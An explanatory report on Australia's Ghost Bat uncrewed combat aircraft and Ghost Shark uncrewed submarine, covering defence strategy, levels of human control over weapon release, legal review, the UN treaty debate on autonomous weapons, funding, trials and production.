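# Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark: Australia's autonomous combat aircraft and undersea vehicle

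## Why Australia wants autonomous military vehicles, and who controls their weapons

Boeing Defence Australia builds the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed military aircraft. Anduril Australia builds Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, for the Royal Australian Navy. Both companies are subsidiaries of American firms. As of December 2026, Ghost Shark is in production. Ghost Bat has destroyed a target drone with a missile in a trial, but is still moving from test aircraft to operational fleet.

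### Distance, numbers and denial

Australia has a small force to defend a continent. Its air force flies roughly a hundred fighters, and its navy has six Collins-class submarines, the oldest of which entered service in 1996. Distance limits how many of these can patrol at once, since a jet from a northern base burns much of its fuel getting to and from its patrol area, and a submarine spends part of every voyage in transit. The force also has to operate away from the coast. In an account of the government's new strategy by the Australian Department of Defence (2026), Richard Marles, the defence minister, argued that an island trading nation depends on its sea lanes, so the geography of its security "lies well beyond our coastline".

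Buying more crewed machines is slow and expensive. The same account puts planned spending on undersea warfare at up to A$130 billion over ten years, covering both nuclear-powered submarines and uncrewed vessels. By comparison, Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* gives A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark and more than A$2 billion for Ghost Bat. An uncrewed vehicle needs no cockpit or bunks, and a commander can send it somewhere too dangerous for people. It will not do everything a crewed submarine or fighter does, so its appeal is as an addition to the crewed fleet.

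The military idea behind this is the "strategy of denial", which the government made the cornerstone of its defence planning in 2024 and kept in the 2026 National Defence Strategy. Australia tries to deter adversaries by persuading them that an attempt to project force against it would fail, whereas a strategy of punishment would threaten retaliation afterwards. Spreading many sensors and weapons across the sea and air approaches helps, because an attacker has to find and deal with each one. The Australian Department of Defence's accompanying release, *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026), lists wider use of autonomous and uncrewed systems and greater self-reliance among the priorities of a A$425 billion ten-year plan.

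Turillazzi, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, concludes that AI could strengthen deterrence but also brings new risks of escalation. For example, an opponent may shoot more readily at a machine with nobody aboard, and neither side has much experience judging how serious such an attack is.

### Autonomy, task by task

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering each step, so calling a machine autonomous means little unless the task is specified. An uncrewed aircraft might have orders to fly to a strait, look for an enemy frigate and attack it if a commander approves.

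The navigation software holds the route, corrects for wind and brings the aircraft home, much as an airliner's autopilot does. Threat avoidance is more demanding. When sensors detect a hostile radar, the software turns the aircraft away sooner than a person at the far end of a radio link could. To identify targets, the software matches a radar return or camera image against the ship types it has on file, but at long range it may mistake a merchant vessel for a frigate. The final function is weapon release. The power to decide that a weapon may be fired is called weapon release authority, and most of the legal argument is about who holds it.

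The same aircraft can fly this mission with very different levels of human control over its weapons. With a "human in the loop", the software might fly and dodge on its own and mark a ship as a probable frigate, then wait while an officer studies the picture and decides whether to order it to fire. With a "human on the loop", the software would fire unless the officer stepped in. Or a commander might approve, before take-off, an attack on any frigate of a certain class inside a marked area of sea for the next two hours, and the aircraft might be out of contact when it fires. In that case a person has still decided to attack a class of ship, but nobody has looked at the particular ship that gets hit.

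Diplomats have spent years trying to define that difference. A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026 the group's chair put on record how delegations understood a later wording, according to an automatic UN transcript of the session. They understood it to cover what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If the personnel planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation of ships, that is a specific group of targets. If they have named only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the system falls inside the characterisation. It seems to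 follow that an aircraft could count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if officers approved every shot, as long as its software could choose targets without them.

### From prototype to program of record

A prototype is built mainly to find out whether a design works and what it would cost to build in quantity. The money usually comes from research or innovation funds, and nobody has promised to buy more. A program of record is a project with its own approved place in the defence budget. The term is American, but Australian ministers and companies now use it too.

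Turning a prototype into a fleet in service takes several decisions by different people. The air force or navy has to want the vehicle enough to give up something else for it. Defence then turns the test results into a requirement: how many vehicles, with which sensors and weapons, by what date, and at what price to buy and run. Large Australian projects traditionally go to ministers twice, at "first pass" to narrow the options and at "second pass" to release the money for a purchase. Only then can Defence sign the production contract and arrange bases, spares, training and formal acceptance into service. A prototype can perform well in every trial and still be dropped at one of these steps because no service has given it enough priority. Ghost Shark began in 2022 as a jointly funded development of three prototypes, and the government committed to a production fleet in September 2025. *Australia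 Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (Byrne, 2026) dates the first vehicle off the production line to October 2025.

### The rules for an armed machine

Australia must also check whether a weapon is legal during this process. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether a force can direct it at military targets and limit its effects on civilians. For an ordinary missile, the last question is largely about accuracy. For a system that picks its own target, reviewers also need evidence that the software can tell a warship from a ferry in bad weather, in crowded water and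 under jamming.

Australia has put some effort into making such reviews work. Government and independent experts first met to discuss them in Sydney in March 2023, and a second meeting drew participants from eight states, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2024). But a state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Software also raises a problem that the drafters of 1977 did not face, since an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it. This matters for any vehicle whose maker plans to keep improving its code. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France and the United States both said that work on reviewing modified systems was unfinished, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

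According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, Australia set out its broader approach to control in March 2019, when it submitted a paper on its "system of control" to the UN experts. Under this system, people control a weapon through a series of steps: law and design, then testing and training, then the orders and targeting rules for a given operation, and finally an evaluation of what happened. Control therefore does not depend on any single moment, such as the pressing of a button. McLaughlin (2021), in *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, presented the concept to a Canberra defence conference and also asked what risks an early and comprehensive ban would bring. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) includes an analysis of the paper as a bridge between broad principles and measurable standards. According to the analysis, Australia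 had yet to publish the principles themselves.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers all AI in the armed forces and the department, from research to decommissioning. It requires that the use of AI be lawful, that controls be proportionate to the risk, and that the use of AI follow five principles. Under these principles, systems are to be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and built so that people can detect and correct bias and unintended harm. For weapons, staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at which stages.

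The policy relies mainly on the Accountable Officer, a named official who is accountable for an AI system during one stage of its life. When the system moves from acquisition into service, a new officer takes over, and the two must document the handover and the system's risks and limits. Nobody can transfer accountability to the technology. The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model". The policy's examples include human in the loop, human on the loop, and teams of machines working with machines.

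An Australian official will therefore always be answerable for an armed Ghost Bat or Ghost Shark, but the policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot or set any other minimum requirement for weapon release. The official accountable for the risk also judges how much human control it calls for. Testing is one of the main safeguards, but the policy sets no standard that a weapon must meet. The public policy alone would allow a wide range of arrangements, though Defence may have stricter rules in classified orders or in the instructions for each operation.

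### The argument over a treaty

Campaigners want a firmer limit that also binds other countries. States are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by September 2026, and 76 were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

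Their first argument is about responsibility. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the experts in March that real accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. If an officer could not have foreseen which ship the software would choose, naming that officer as responsible afterwards looks like a formality. Supporters also fear that countries will interpret the law differently, which Austria warned at the September meeting could undermine the law itself. In the general debate (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026), Sri Lanka proposed prohibiting systems that operate outside human control and those that target human beings directly. New Zealand, Australia's closest neighbour in most defence matters, called in the same debate for a binding framework. Byrne complains that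 Canberra appears unwilling to accept any limits.

In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement from about 2018, the Australian Mission in Geneva said that unpredictable systems have no military utility and that a ban was premature. Australia's tone has since become more cooperative. In May 2025 the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) spoke for 21 states in welcoming the experts' progress, and that November Australia (2025) said it remained convinced that the CCW was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies. Its position on a new binding instrument has changed less. Powell reported in 2026 that Australia, like Russia and the United States, opposed one on the ground that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The government's reply to the campaigners rests on that argument, the Article 36 reviews and the layers of control in its own policy.

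Some support for this reply comes from outside government. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales whom Powell interviewed, points out that a human in the loop needs a reliable communications link, and that a force with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted vehicle. This matters most under water, where radio barely travels. Baker also doubts that the person in the loop would change much, because people tend to accept what an automated system suggests. These are good objections to a rule that someone must approve every shot, but they are weaker against the text under discussion in Geneva, which, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". A commander could meet that requirement by restricting the area, duration and types of target in advance.

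Both sides accept that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must answer for them, and in September 2026 the expert group agreed by consensus that control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law. The two sides disagree about when people must exercise control. A study that SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote with the International Committee of the Red Cross focused on control during the weapon's use, whereas Australia also counts design, testing and training as control. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct control in every phase.

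They also disagree about who should check compliance. Glen Schafer, who used to run a Defence-backed research centre on trusted autonomy, told Powell that a system that records every data point and decision would let investigators prove compliance later. Those records would be useful evidence, provided someone outside the chain of command could see them. Australia's outside scrutiny currently comes from parliamentary committees and the auditor-general, neither of which approves weapons. A treaty could set a common minimum standard, but it would probably also rely on each state to inspect its own software.

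Governments also have to decide where to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. SafeGround's campaign primer, *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), judged that the CCW experts had been unable to reach a meaningful outcome. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, and according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On the last morning, Løvold reports, delegates settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without fixing its legal status. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters must now negotiate outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. Australia joined the resulting landmine treaty, but it has so far continued to support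 the CCW as the forum for autonomous weapons.

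## Ghost Bat: the uncrewed combat aircraft

Boeing unveiled the aircraft that became Ghost Bat at the Avalon air show, near Melbourne, on 27 February 2019. Boeing named it the Airpower Teaming System, and the government called it a "loyal wingman", after the pilot who flies beside a formation's leader. The aircraft's first job, before weapons were introduced, was mainly to carry extra sensors or electronic-warfare equipment for the crewed aircraft beside it, according to the journalist Andrew McLaughlin (2025) in *Air Force's Ghost Bat combat drone program given official go-ahead*.

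### From loyal wingman to program of record

The government began with a small commitment of about A$10 million a year, up to A$40 million, for a "concept demonstrator" (Australian Department of Defence, 2019). Boeing paid for most of the development (World of Aviation, 2019). The first aircraft flew at the Woomera test range in South Australia at the end of February 2021. Ministers then announced money for three more aircraft so that the air force could work out how to fly them with crewed jets (Australian Government, *Loyal Wingman aircraft takes first flight*, 2021).

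In May 2022 Peter Dutton, then defence minister, promised seven more Ghost Bats that would enter service within two years, Australian Defence Magazine reported. Ghost Bat was still being tested when that deadline passed. By early 2025 the air force seemed to regard Ghost Bat largely as a way to learn about uncrewed aircraft, and expected later types to descend from it, according to Shephard Media's *Avalon 2025* (2025).

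On 9 December 2025, a day after Ghost Bat first shot down a target, defence industry minister Pat Conroy announced the decision to put it into service at a press conference in Sydney (Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025)). Ghost Bat became a program of record under project AIR6015.

### The aircraft and its three versions

Ghost Bat is 11.7 metres long, about three-quarters the length of an F-35A fighter, and has a range of 3,700 kilometres, according to New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* (2026). If it has to return on the same load of fuel, it can fly out at most 1,850 kilometres, and less if it spends time on patrol.

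The Aviationist (2025) reported that the Ghost Bat's nose has 1.5 cubic metres for interchangeable payloads, such as a surveillance radar or equipment for detecting and jamming enemy signals. Some aircraft also have an infrared search and track sensor, which finds other aircraft by their heat without emitting a signal that an enemy could detect. Conroy argued that an adversary who sees a Ghost Bat will not know whether it is carrying sensors or missiles.

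Several Ghost Bats can combine their sensor data and send it to a crewed aircraft over a data link. An operator on the ground or aboard an E-7A Wedgetail (the air force's airborne radar and command aircraft) might send them an order to patrol or intercept, and the software then works out how to fly the mission.

The eight Block 1 aircraft are for testing. According to The Aviationist, Block 2 has much the same airframe but without the "dogtooth", a notch in the front edge of the wing. It also has a new navigation unit and parts that are easier to maintain.

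Block 3 is a bigger change, with wings about 25% larger and room for another 900 kilograms of fuel, weapons and equipment, according to details Boeing gave in June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*). The aircraft could then weigh up to 5,400 kilograms at take-off, including 2,000 kilograms of useful load. Its internal bays would hold two AIM-120 air-to-air missiles or four small bombs. Carrying missiles internally helps keep the aircraft stealthy, because missiles hung under the body reflect radar. Block 3 also gets a data link that works beyond the line of sight, so its controller can be outside direct radio range.

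Reports differ on which version will enter service first. AIN's *Full Speed Ahead for Boeing MQ-28 Collaborative Combat Ghost Bat* treats Block 3 as the initial operational model. But the Australian Department of Defence's announcement, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), describes the six new Block 2 aircraft as "operational" and the Block 3 as a prototype. Only one Block 3 is on order, so the first operational unit will probably have to rely on Block 2.

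### What the money bought

Public funding has come in five steps. The Australian Department of Defence's *More funding to fuel Ghost Bat* (2024) describes the fourth. In it, Conroy said most of the money would go into the technology that lets Ghost Bats work with each other and with crewed aircraft.

| Date | Sum | What it was for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Up to A$40 million | Concept demonstrator, with Boeing paying most of the cost | Australian Department of Defence |
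| March 2021 | A$115 million | Three more aircraft, to develop tactics | Australian Government |
| May 2022 | A$454 million | Seven more aircraft | Australian Defence Magazine |
| February 2024 | A$399 million | Three Block 2 aircraft, sensors and, above all, teaming technology | Australian Department of Defence |
| December 2025 | About A$1.4 billion | Six Block 2 aircraft, one Block 3 prototype, sensors, command systems and ground infrastructure | Australian Department of Defence |

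The first four sums total A$1,008 million, consistent with the "over AUD$1 billion to date" that Boeing (2025) gave when it announced its share of the fifth, a contract worth A$754 million. The three-year contract pays Boeing to "deliver, develop and support" seven aircraft and to work on the wider system and its infrastructure. EX2's *Ghost Bat to go into production* confirms that the A$754 million is part of the A$1.4 billion, so the two should not be added.

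Australia has now contracted for 18 aircraft: eight Block 1, nine Block 2 and one Block 3. Earlier reports gave ten Block 1. That number dates from 2022, when Defence told Kadidal (*Australia to acquire 10 MQ-28A Ghost Bats*) that it would own three aircraft from an earlier contract and the seven that Dutton had just announced. Three older prototypes did not belong to the Commonwealth, but some reports had counted them to reach 13. According to Kadidal's *Australia funds three MQ-28A Block 2 aircraft, key systems*, Boeing still had a contract for ten in February 2024, but a Defence spokesperson said the company had built eight. Later counts use eight. The announcements do not explain the change, and the shortfall may be larger than two, since McLaughlin's total of eight seems to include the early prototypes.

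None of these sums is the price of a single Ghost Bat, and the cost of building one more is not public. Dividing A$754 million by seven gives about A$108 million per aircraft, but the contract also covers Block 3 development, support and infrastructure, and Boeing has not published the split. The same calculation gives A$65 million per aircraft for the 2022 money, A$133 million for the 2024 money, and A$233 million for the A$1.4 billion contract for six aircraft reported by Reuters.

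Conroy did say that each Ghost Bat should cost 10% as much as a crewed combat aircraft, but he did not say which aircraft. If he meant an F-35A, which costs very roughly US$80 million to US$100 million, the target is about A$12 million to A$15 million. He said larger orders would bring the cost closer to that target.

### The 2025 demonstrations and the missile shot

The air force set Boeing a series of demonstrations for 2025, covering the first four steps of an air combat engagement: find, fix, track and target. In early April a Ghost Bat flew from RAAF Base Tindal in the Northern Territory, its first flight outside the Woomera range. In another trial, which Boeing (2025) announced in June, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats in flight and a virtual third on a mission against an airborne target, which The Aviationist described as simulated.

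Boeing finished the demonstrations in June, four months early, according to its statement in EDR Magazine's *Boeing, RAAF Prove MQ-28 Operational Effectiveness* (2025). By September, the eight aircraft had flown 150 hours, an average of less than 20 hours each over more than four years, and their digital versions had completed more than 20,000 hours of virtual testing. Evidence about how the software behaves therefore came mostly from simulation, and the statement included no scores or failures that would let outsiders judge the results.

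The live missile test, described by Boeing (2025), took place at Woomera on 8 December 2025. A Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places, and an operator in the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat. The Super Hornet flew in formation with it, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat then moved into position. According to AIN, its own software calculated the firing solution (when and how to launch the missile to reach the target). The E-7A operator authorised the attack, and the Ghost Bat destroyed the target, a Phoenix jet drone, with an AIM-120.

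Breaking Defense's *Aussies buy seven more MQ-28 Ghost Bat CCAs following live-fire demo* (2025) reports more details from a briefing by Boeing executives. The operator gave four main commands: take off, patrol, commit to an interception, and arm and fire. After launching the missile, the Ghost Bat sent it course corrections, using an electronic-warfare sensor that works much like a radar. The E-7A was 100 to 200 miles behind. Boeing's Glen Ferguson, who runs the program, said the Super Hornet could also have been much further away.

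In this human-in-the-loop engagement, people approved the shot, and a crewed fighter found and identified the target, which may be the hardest part in a real battle. The test is good evidence that Ghost Bat can serve as a forward missile launcher for other aircraft, but much weaker evidence that it could find and attack targets alone. Ferguson called the target "fighter representative" and the range "operationally representative" but disclosed no distance, and Boeing did not say how fast the target drone flew or whether it tried to evade the missile.

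### Valiant Shield and the bomb at Point Mugu

Boeing next took the aircraft overseas. In May 2026 the Ghost Bat made three flights from Point Mugu, a US Navy base in California. Dukes (2026) wrote in Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* that the flights were partly meant to show potential buyers that the aircraft could operate from an allied base. From 21 June to 1 July, a Ghost Bat took part in Valiant Shield, a large US-led exercise in the western Pacific.

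A US Air Force unit that experiments with collaborative combat aircraft led the work on Rota, an island north of Guam. It wanted to learn what it takes to deploy and sustain such aircraft at a basic airfield, according to Tran (2026), in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*. One lesson was that an uncrewed aircraft still needs many people and machines to support it. The ground control unit needed generators and fuel to run them, and the operators needed communications to plan a flight.

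Less is known about the flying. The Ghost Bat flew with an F-15EX fighter over the Philippine Sea, and the US Air Force had planned defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft. Kadidal (2026) notes in *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* that the Air Force did not specify what the two aircraft did together. Boeing's statement in Joint Forces News' *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026) names eight types of crewed aircraft that took part alongside the Ghost Bat but gives no results.

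On 1 December 2026 Boeing announced that a Ghost Bat had released its first bomb, a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, at the Point Mugu range. The aircraft took off and flew to a release position by itself, choosing a path that reduced its exposure to simulated threats. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that a Boeing operator at a ground control station then authorised the attack, and that the Ghost Bat released the bomb towards a designated ground target and landed by itself. A Super Hornet accompanied it on departure as a safety aircraft.

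The Ghost Bat had less help from other aircraft than at Woomera, but its task was also simpler because someone had already designated the target. Boeing has not disclosed who designated it or how, what type of target it was, or the conditions of the release. Boeing's video shows ground crew loading an inert bomb, which has no live warhead. This is common in testing, and testers can still check the bomb's guidance, but the published details are too few to judge its accuracy. Boeing also gave no date for the release. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*, points out that Boeing again referred to three flights at Point Mugu, the number it had reported in May, which leaves the timing unclear.

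Newdick and Rogoway note that other drones of this kind had released weapons before. The bomb test mainly showed that Boeing could add a second type of weapon within a year of the first, using the same pylon under the body. Boeing had fitted and tested the first weapon, a missile, in about eight months. Quick changes are useful to an air force, but each may require a new Article 36 review.

### Cost, numbers and survival

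The main outside criticism is that Defence should not concentrate only on small numbers of complex machines such as Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, made this argument in *Aligning for advantage* (2025). It recommended a "high–low mix", in which the forces also design, test and deploy cheaper systems quickly.

The government's own ambition partly supports this criticism. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, which means about 300 for a force of about a hundred fighters. At A$108 million each, 300 Ghost Bats would cost about A$32 billion. At the target price they would cost about A$4 billion, close to the A$4.3 billion minimum that the government then planned to spend on all uncrewed aircraft over a decade. The ratio looks affordable only if Boeing gets near the target price or if cheaper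 drones make up much of the total. Conroy spoke of uncrewed platforms in general, so his goal allows for cheaper drones, an approach similar to the one ASPI recommends.

Greater range and survivability tend to raise the price. *Future RAAF air combat capability (1)*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, argues that such aircraft need long endurance, high performance and ideally the ability to refuel in the air. It concedes that these features cost more and warns that Australia could become unable to buy large numbers. Block 3 involves the same trade-off. Its larger wing carries more fuel and its bays preserve its stealth, but it is a bigger aircraft, and Boeing has not said how much that adds to the price. Fuel and weapons must also share the same 2,000 kilograms, which Ferguson presents as letting the operator choose between endurance and firepower.

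Supporters reply that Ghost Bat does not have to survive as reliably as a crewed fighter. The Strategist's *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat* proposes sending larger numbers of armed Ghost Bats ahead as "missile trucks", so that pilots need not risk moving forward to shoot. This is sensible if the air force can accept losing some of them. A commander with nine Block 2 aircraft may be nearly as careful with them as with fighters. The published tests do not show how many would survive, since the only threats Boeing mentions in the two weapon tests were the simulated ones at Point Mugu.

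### The factory and the search for buyers

Boeing's contract calls for an operational capability by 2028, about four years later than Dutton promised. Conroy said in December 2025 that the first Block 2 aircraft would be complete by the end of 2026, and AIN later reported that one was in ground tests. The Australian Department of Defence's *The next decade of investment* lists "scaling" the program among the government's April 2026 plans but gives no number of aircraft.

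Production is moving from Fishermans Bend in Melbourne to a new factory at Wellcamp Airport, near Toowoomba in Queensland. Amy List, who heads Boeing Defence Australia, declined to say how long an aircraft takes to build but said the factory could expand with demand. Boeing hopes some of that demand will come from abroad. Conroy has made Ghost Bat one of the first five campaigns of a new government office for defence exports, and expects foreign orders to help lower the price.

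The obvious customer is the United States, which signed a joint development arrangement with Australia in March 2023. But Ghost Bat was not in the first round of the US Air Force's program for such aircraft. American rivals are advancing, and one of them, the YFQ-44A, has fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The US Navy has shown interest in Ghost Bat, although Newdick and Rogoway found it unclear how far that interest goes.

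Boeing is also offering to let customers build the aircraft in their own countries, using robotic methods it developed for the 787 airliner. That could win over governments that want jobs and control of their own supply. But the Toowoomba factory would then build fewer aircraft, and Australia might save less on each one.

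## Ghost Shark: the uncrewed submarine

Ghost Shark is an extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle (XL-AUV), an uncrewed submarine big enough to carry large payloads over long distances. The Royal Australian Navy wants it for surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. Anduril Australia builds it in Sydney, having developed it with the navy and the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Department of Defence's research arm.

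Janes describes Ghost Shark as based on Dive-XL, which Anduril sells to other customers. Anduril calls Dive-XL the "commercial baseline" for Ghost Shark in an announcement carried by Seapower. Neither source lists the differences between the two vehicles. The Sydney factory can build both.

### A hull full of water

A crewed submarine has to keep its crew in air at normal pressure. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere every ten metres of depth, so at 300 metres each square metre of hull bears roughly 300 tonnes. The hull must be thick, almost perfectly round and free of weak welds, which makes it slow and expensive to build.

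Ghost Shark avoids most of that expense because seawater fills much of the space inside its outer shell. The water presses equally on both sides of the shell, so the shell only has to hold its shape and protect what is inside. Small sealed compartments keep the electronics dry. They still have to resist the full pressure, but narrower compartments need thinner walls. For the same depth and material, a compartment half a metre wide needs a wall about a tenth as thick as that of a hull five metres across. However, everything outside the compartments must tolerate salt water and pressure, and when the vehicle speeds up, it must also accelerate the water inside it.

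The payload bay is modular, so the navy can fit different equipment for each mission. Anduril told the defence news site TWZ in 2024 that there was interest in adding more than a dozen military and commercial payloads (*Everything We Just Learned About The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine*). To swap payloads, technicians have to bolt in the new module, connect power and data, and rebalance the vehicle so that it neither sinks nor floats. The vehicle also has to compensate for the lost weight when it releases something heavy, such as a mine.

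Defence has not published Ghost Shark's exact length, depth, range or endurance. Conroy said the vehicle fits in a "14-foot" shipping container (Australian Department of Defence, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025). He probably meant a standard 40-foot container, which is about 12 metres long, because even the smaller Dive-LD, which Anduril supplied as a test vehicle, is 5.8 metres long (Kerr, *Australia's future extra-large UUV named ‘Ghost Shark’*). Defence has said that vehicles of Ghost Shark's class are usually 10 to 30 metres long (Army Recognition, *Australian Navy Fields Ghost Shark XL-AUV as New Maritime Autonomous Unit Enters Service*). If Ghost Shark fits in the container whole, it is probably 10 to 12 metres long.

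Defense Daily's *Ghost Shark Autonomous Submarine A ‘Mothership’ For Other Autonomous Systems* reports that Anduril designed Ghost Shark to stay at sea for months. Conroy has spoken of missions potentially thousands of kilometres from Australia, but a ship or a C-17 transport aircraft could carry the vehicle part of the way, so its own range may be shorter. Some articles also give it an endurance of 10 days and a depth of nearly 20,000 feet (about 6,000 metres), but SAN's *Ghost Shark making waves in the Pacific* gives those figures for the Dive-LD.

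### Out of radio contact

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. At 100 megahertz, about the frequency of FM radio, a signal loses nearly two-thirds of its amplitude every 2.5 centimetres. At the very low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines, around 20 kilohertz, a signal travels almost two metres before losing that much, so a receiver some way below the surface can still pick up a message. But sending those signals requires enormous antennas on shore, the signals carry little data, and a small vehicle has no practical way to reply on the same frequencies.

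Sound travels much further under water than radio does, at about 1,500 metres a second. A message would take more than a minute to cover 100 kilometres, and most underwater modems work only over much shorter distances. Transmitting also reveals to anyone listening that something is there.

For full two-way communication, the vehicle has to come near the surface and raise a mast. A mast can carry antennas for satellite communication and navigation, cameras, and receivers that detect other ships' radars. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video that shows two deployable masts. An earlier Defence video showed a low mast near the front, with its top apparently blurred, according to TWZ's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater*. Anduril told TWZ that it had avoided large masts along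 the vehicle's back because they would limit the directions in which payloads could leave.

The vehicle also comes up to check its position. Satellite positioning does not work under water, so the vehicle has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error accumulates. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put it 10 kilometres off after 1,000 kilometres. Raising a mast to correct the error gives an enemy radar or lookout a chance to spot the mast.

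While Ghost Shark is under water and out of contact, its software has to decide by itself how to get around a fishing net, whether a failing battery justifies turning back and whether a nearby ship makes it too risky to raise a mast. Planners can write rules for many such cases in advance, but they can't give instructions when something they didn't foresee happens. In Ghost Bat's missile test, by contrast, an operator could follow the engagement over a data link and give commands during it.

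### From partnership to production

The program began in 2022 as a A$140 million partnership to build three prototypes in three years. Kerr dates the agreement to March, while Conroy has dated the project's start to the middle of the year. Defence and Anduril each put in more than A$70 million, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024). Conroy said there that Anduril's money had made the project much easier to approve. The navy received the Dive-LD in December 2022 to begin testing while Anduril designed the larger vehicle.

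In April 2024 Anduril delivered the first prototype, a year early. Conroy announced that production would follow if the vehicle kept meeting its performance targets. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), Defence's body for bringing new technology into use quickly, adopted the project as its "Mission Zero". Defence added A$20.1 million in August 2024. The other two prototypes followed by June 2025, although Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* reports four prototypes in total.

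On 10 September 2025 the government announced a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) says that the contract covers delivery, maintenance and further development, and that the government alone had already invested about A$140 million. That is twice Defence's original share, and the A$20.1 million explains only part of the increase. The government may have spent more on payloads and production facilities, which the A$140 million includes, or it may have counted Anduril's contribution as public money.

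Marles, the defence minister, said the first batch would contain "dozens" of vehicles but declined to give the exact number. If that means 24 to 48, the contract comes to about A$35 million to A$71 million per vehicle, and Anduril would have to deliver roughly five to ten a year. Each vehicle costs less than that to build, because the contract also pays for maintenance and development.

Anduril's Australian chief executive, David Goodrich, said at the announcement that the company had agreed to build the factory long before it had the contract. This explains how Anduril could show a finished vehicle when the factory opened seven weeks later, on 31 October 2025. According to Seapower, the factory covers 7,400 square metres and has a tank for checking buoyancy, electrical systems and safety before sea trials. Anduril planned to move from low-rate to full-scale production in 2026.

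The government also saved time by accepting a "minimum viable capability" and planning to upgrade it later. Conroy said in 2024 that Defence would do this for new designs such as Ghost Shark, instead of spending disproportionate time and money on the last 15% of performance. The navy also does not expect to keep each vehicle for long. Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of navy, said he expected crewed submarines to serve for 30 years but did not expect the first Ghost Shark to serve that long.

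### Deliveries to the navy

In April 2024 Conroy said Anduril would deliver the first production vehicle by the end of 2025. By the time of the contract, the target had moved to January 2026. The first vehicle was finished by the original date but still had to pass tests at sea. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in a November headline that the navy had received it, but the article described delivery as planned for January.

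The navy had very likely received Ghost Shark by mid-April, perhaps in January as planned, but official statements do not confirm the January date. Conroy said in February that the government had moved quickly to deliver Ghost Shark to the navy (Conroy (2026), in *Australian Defence Magazine Congress 2026*), but gave no handover date. Army Recognition reports that Defence stated on 15 April that the navy had taken delivery of Ghost Sharks. The newsletter Ghost Fleet Journal (2026), in *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, cites a Defense News report that the first vehicle went to the navy in early 2026 for testing and acceptance.

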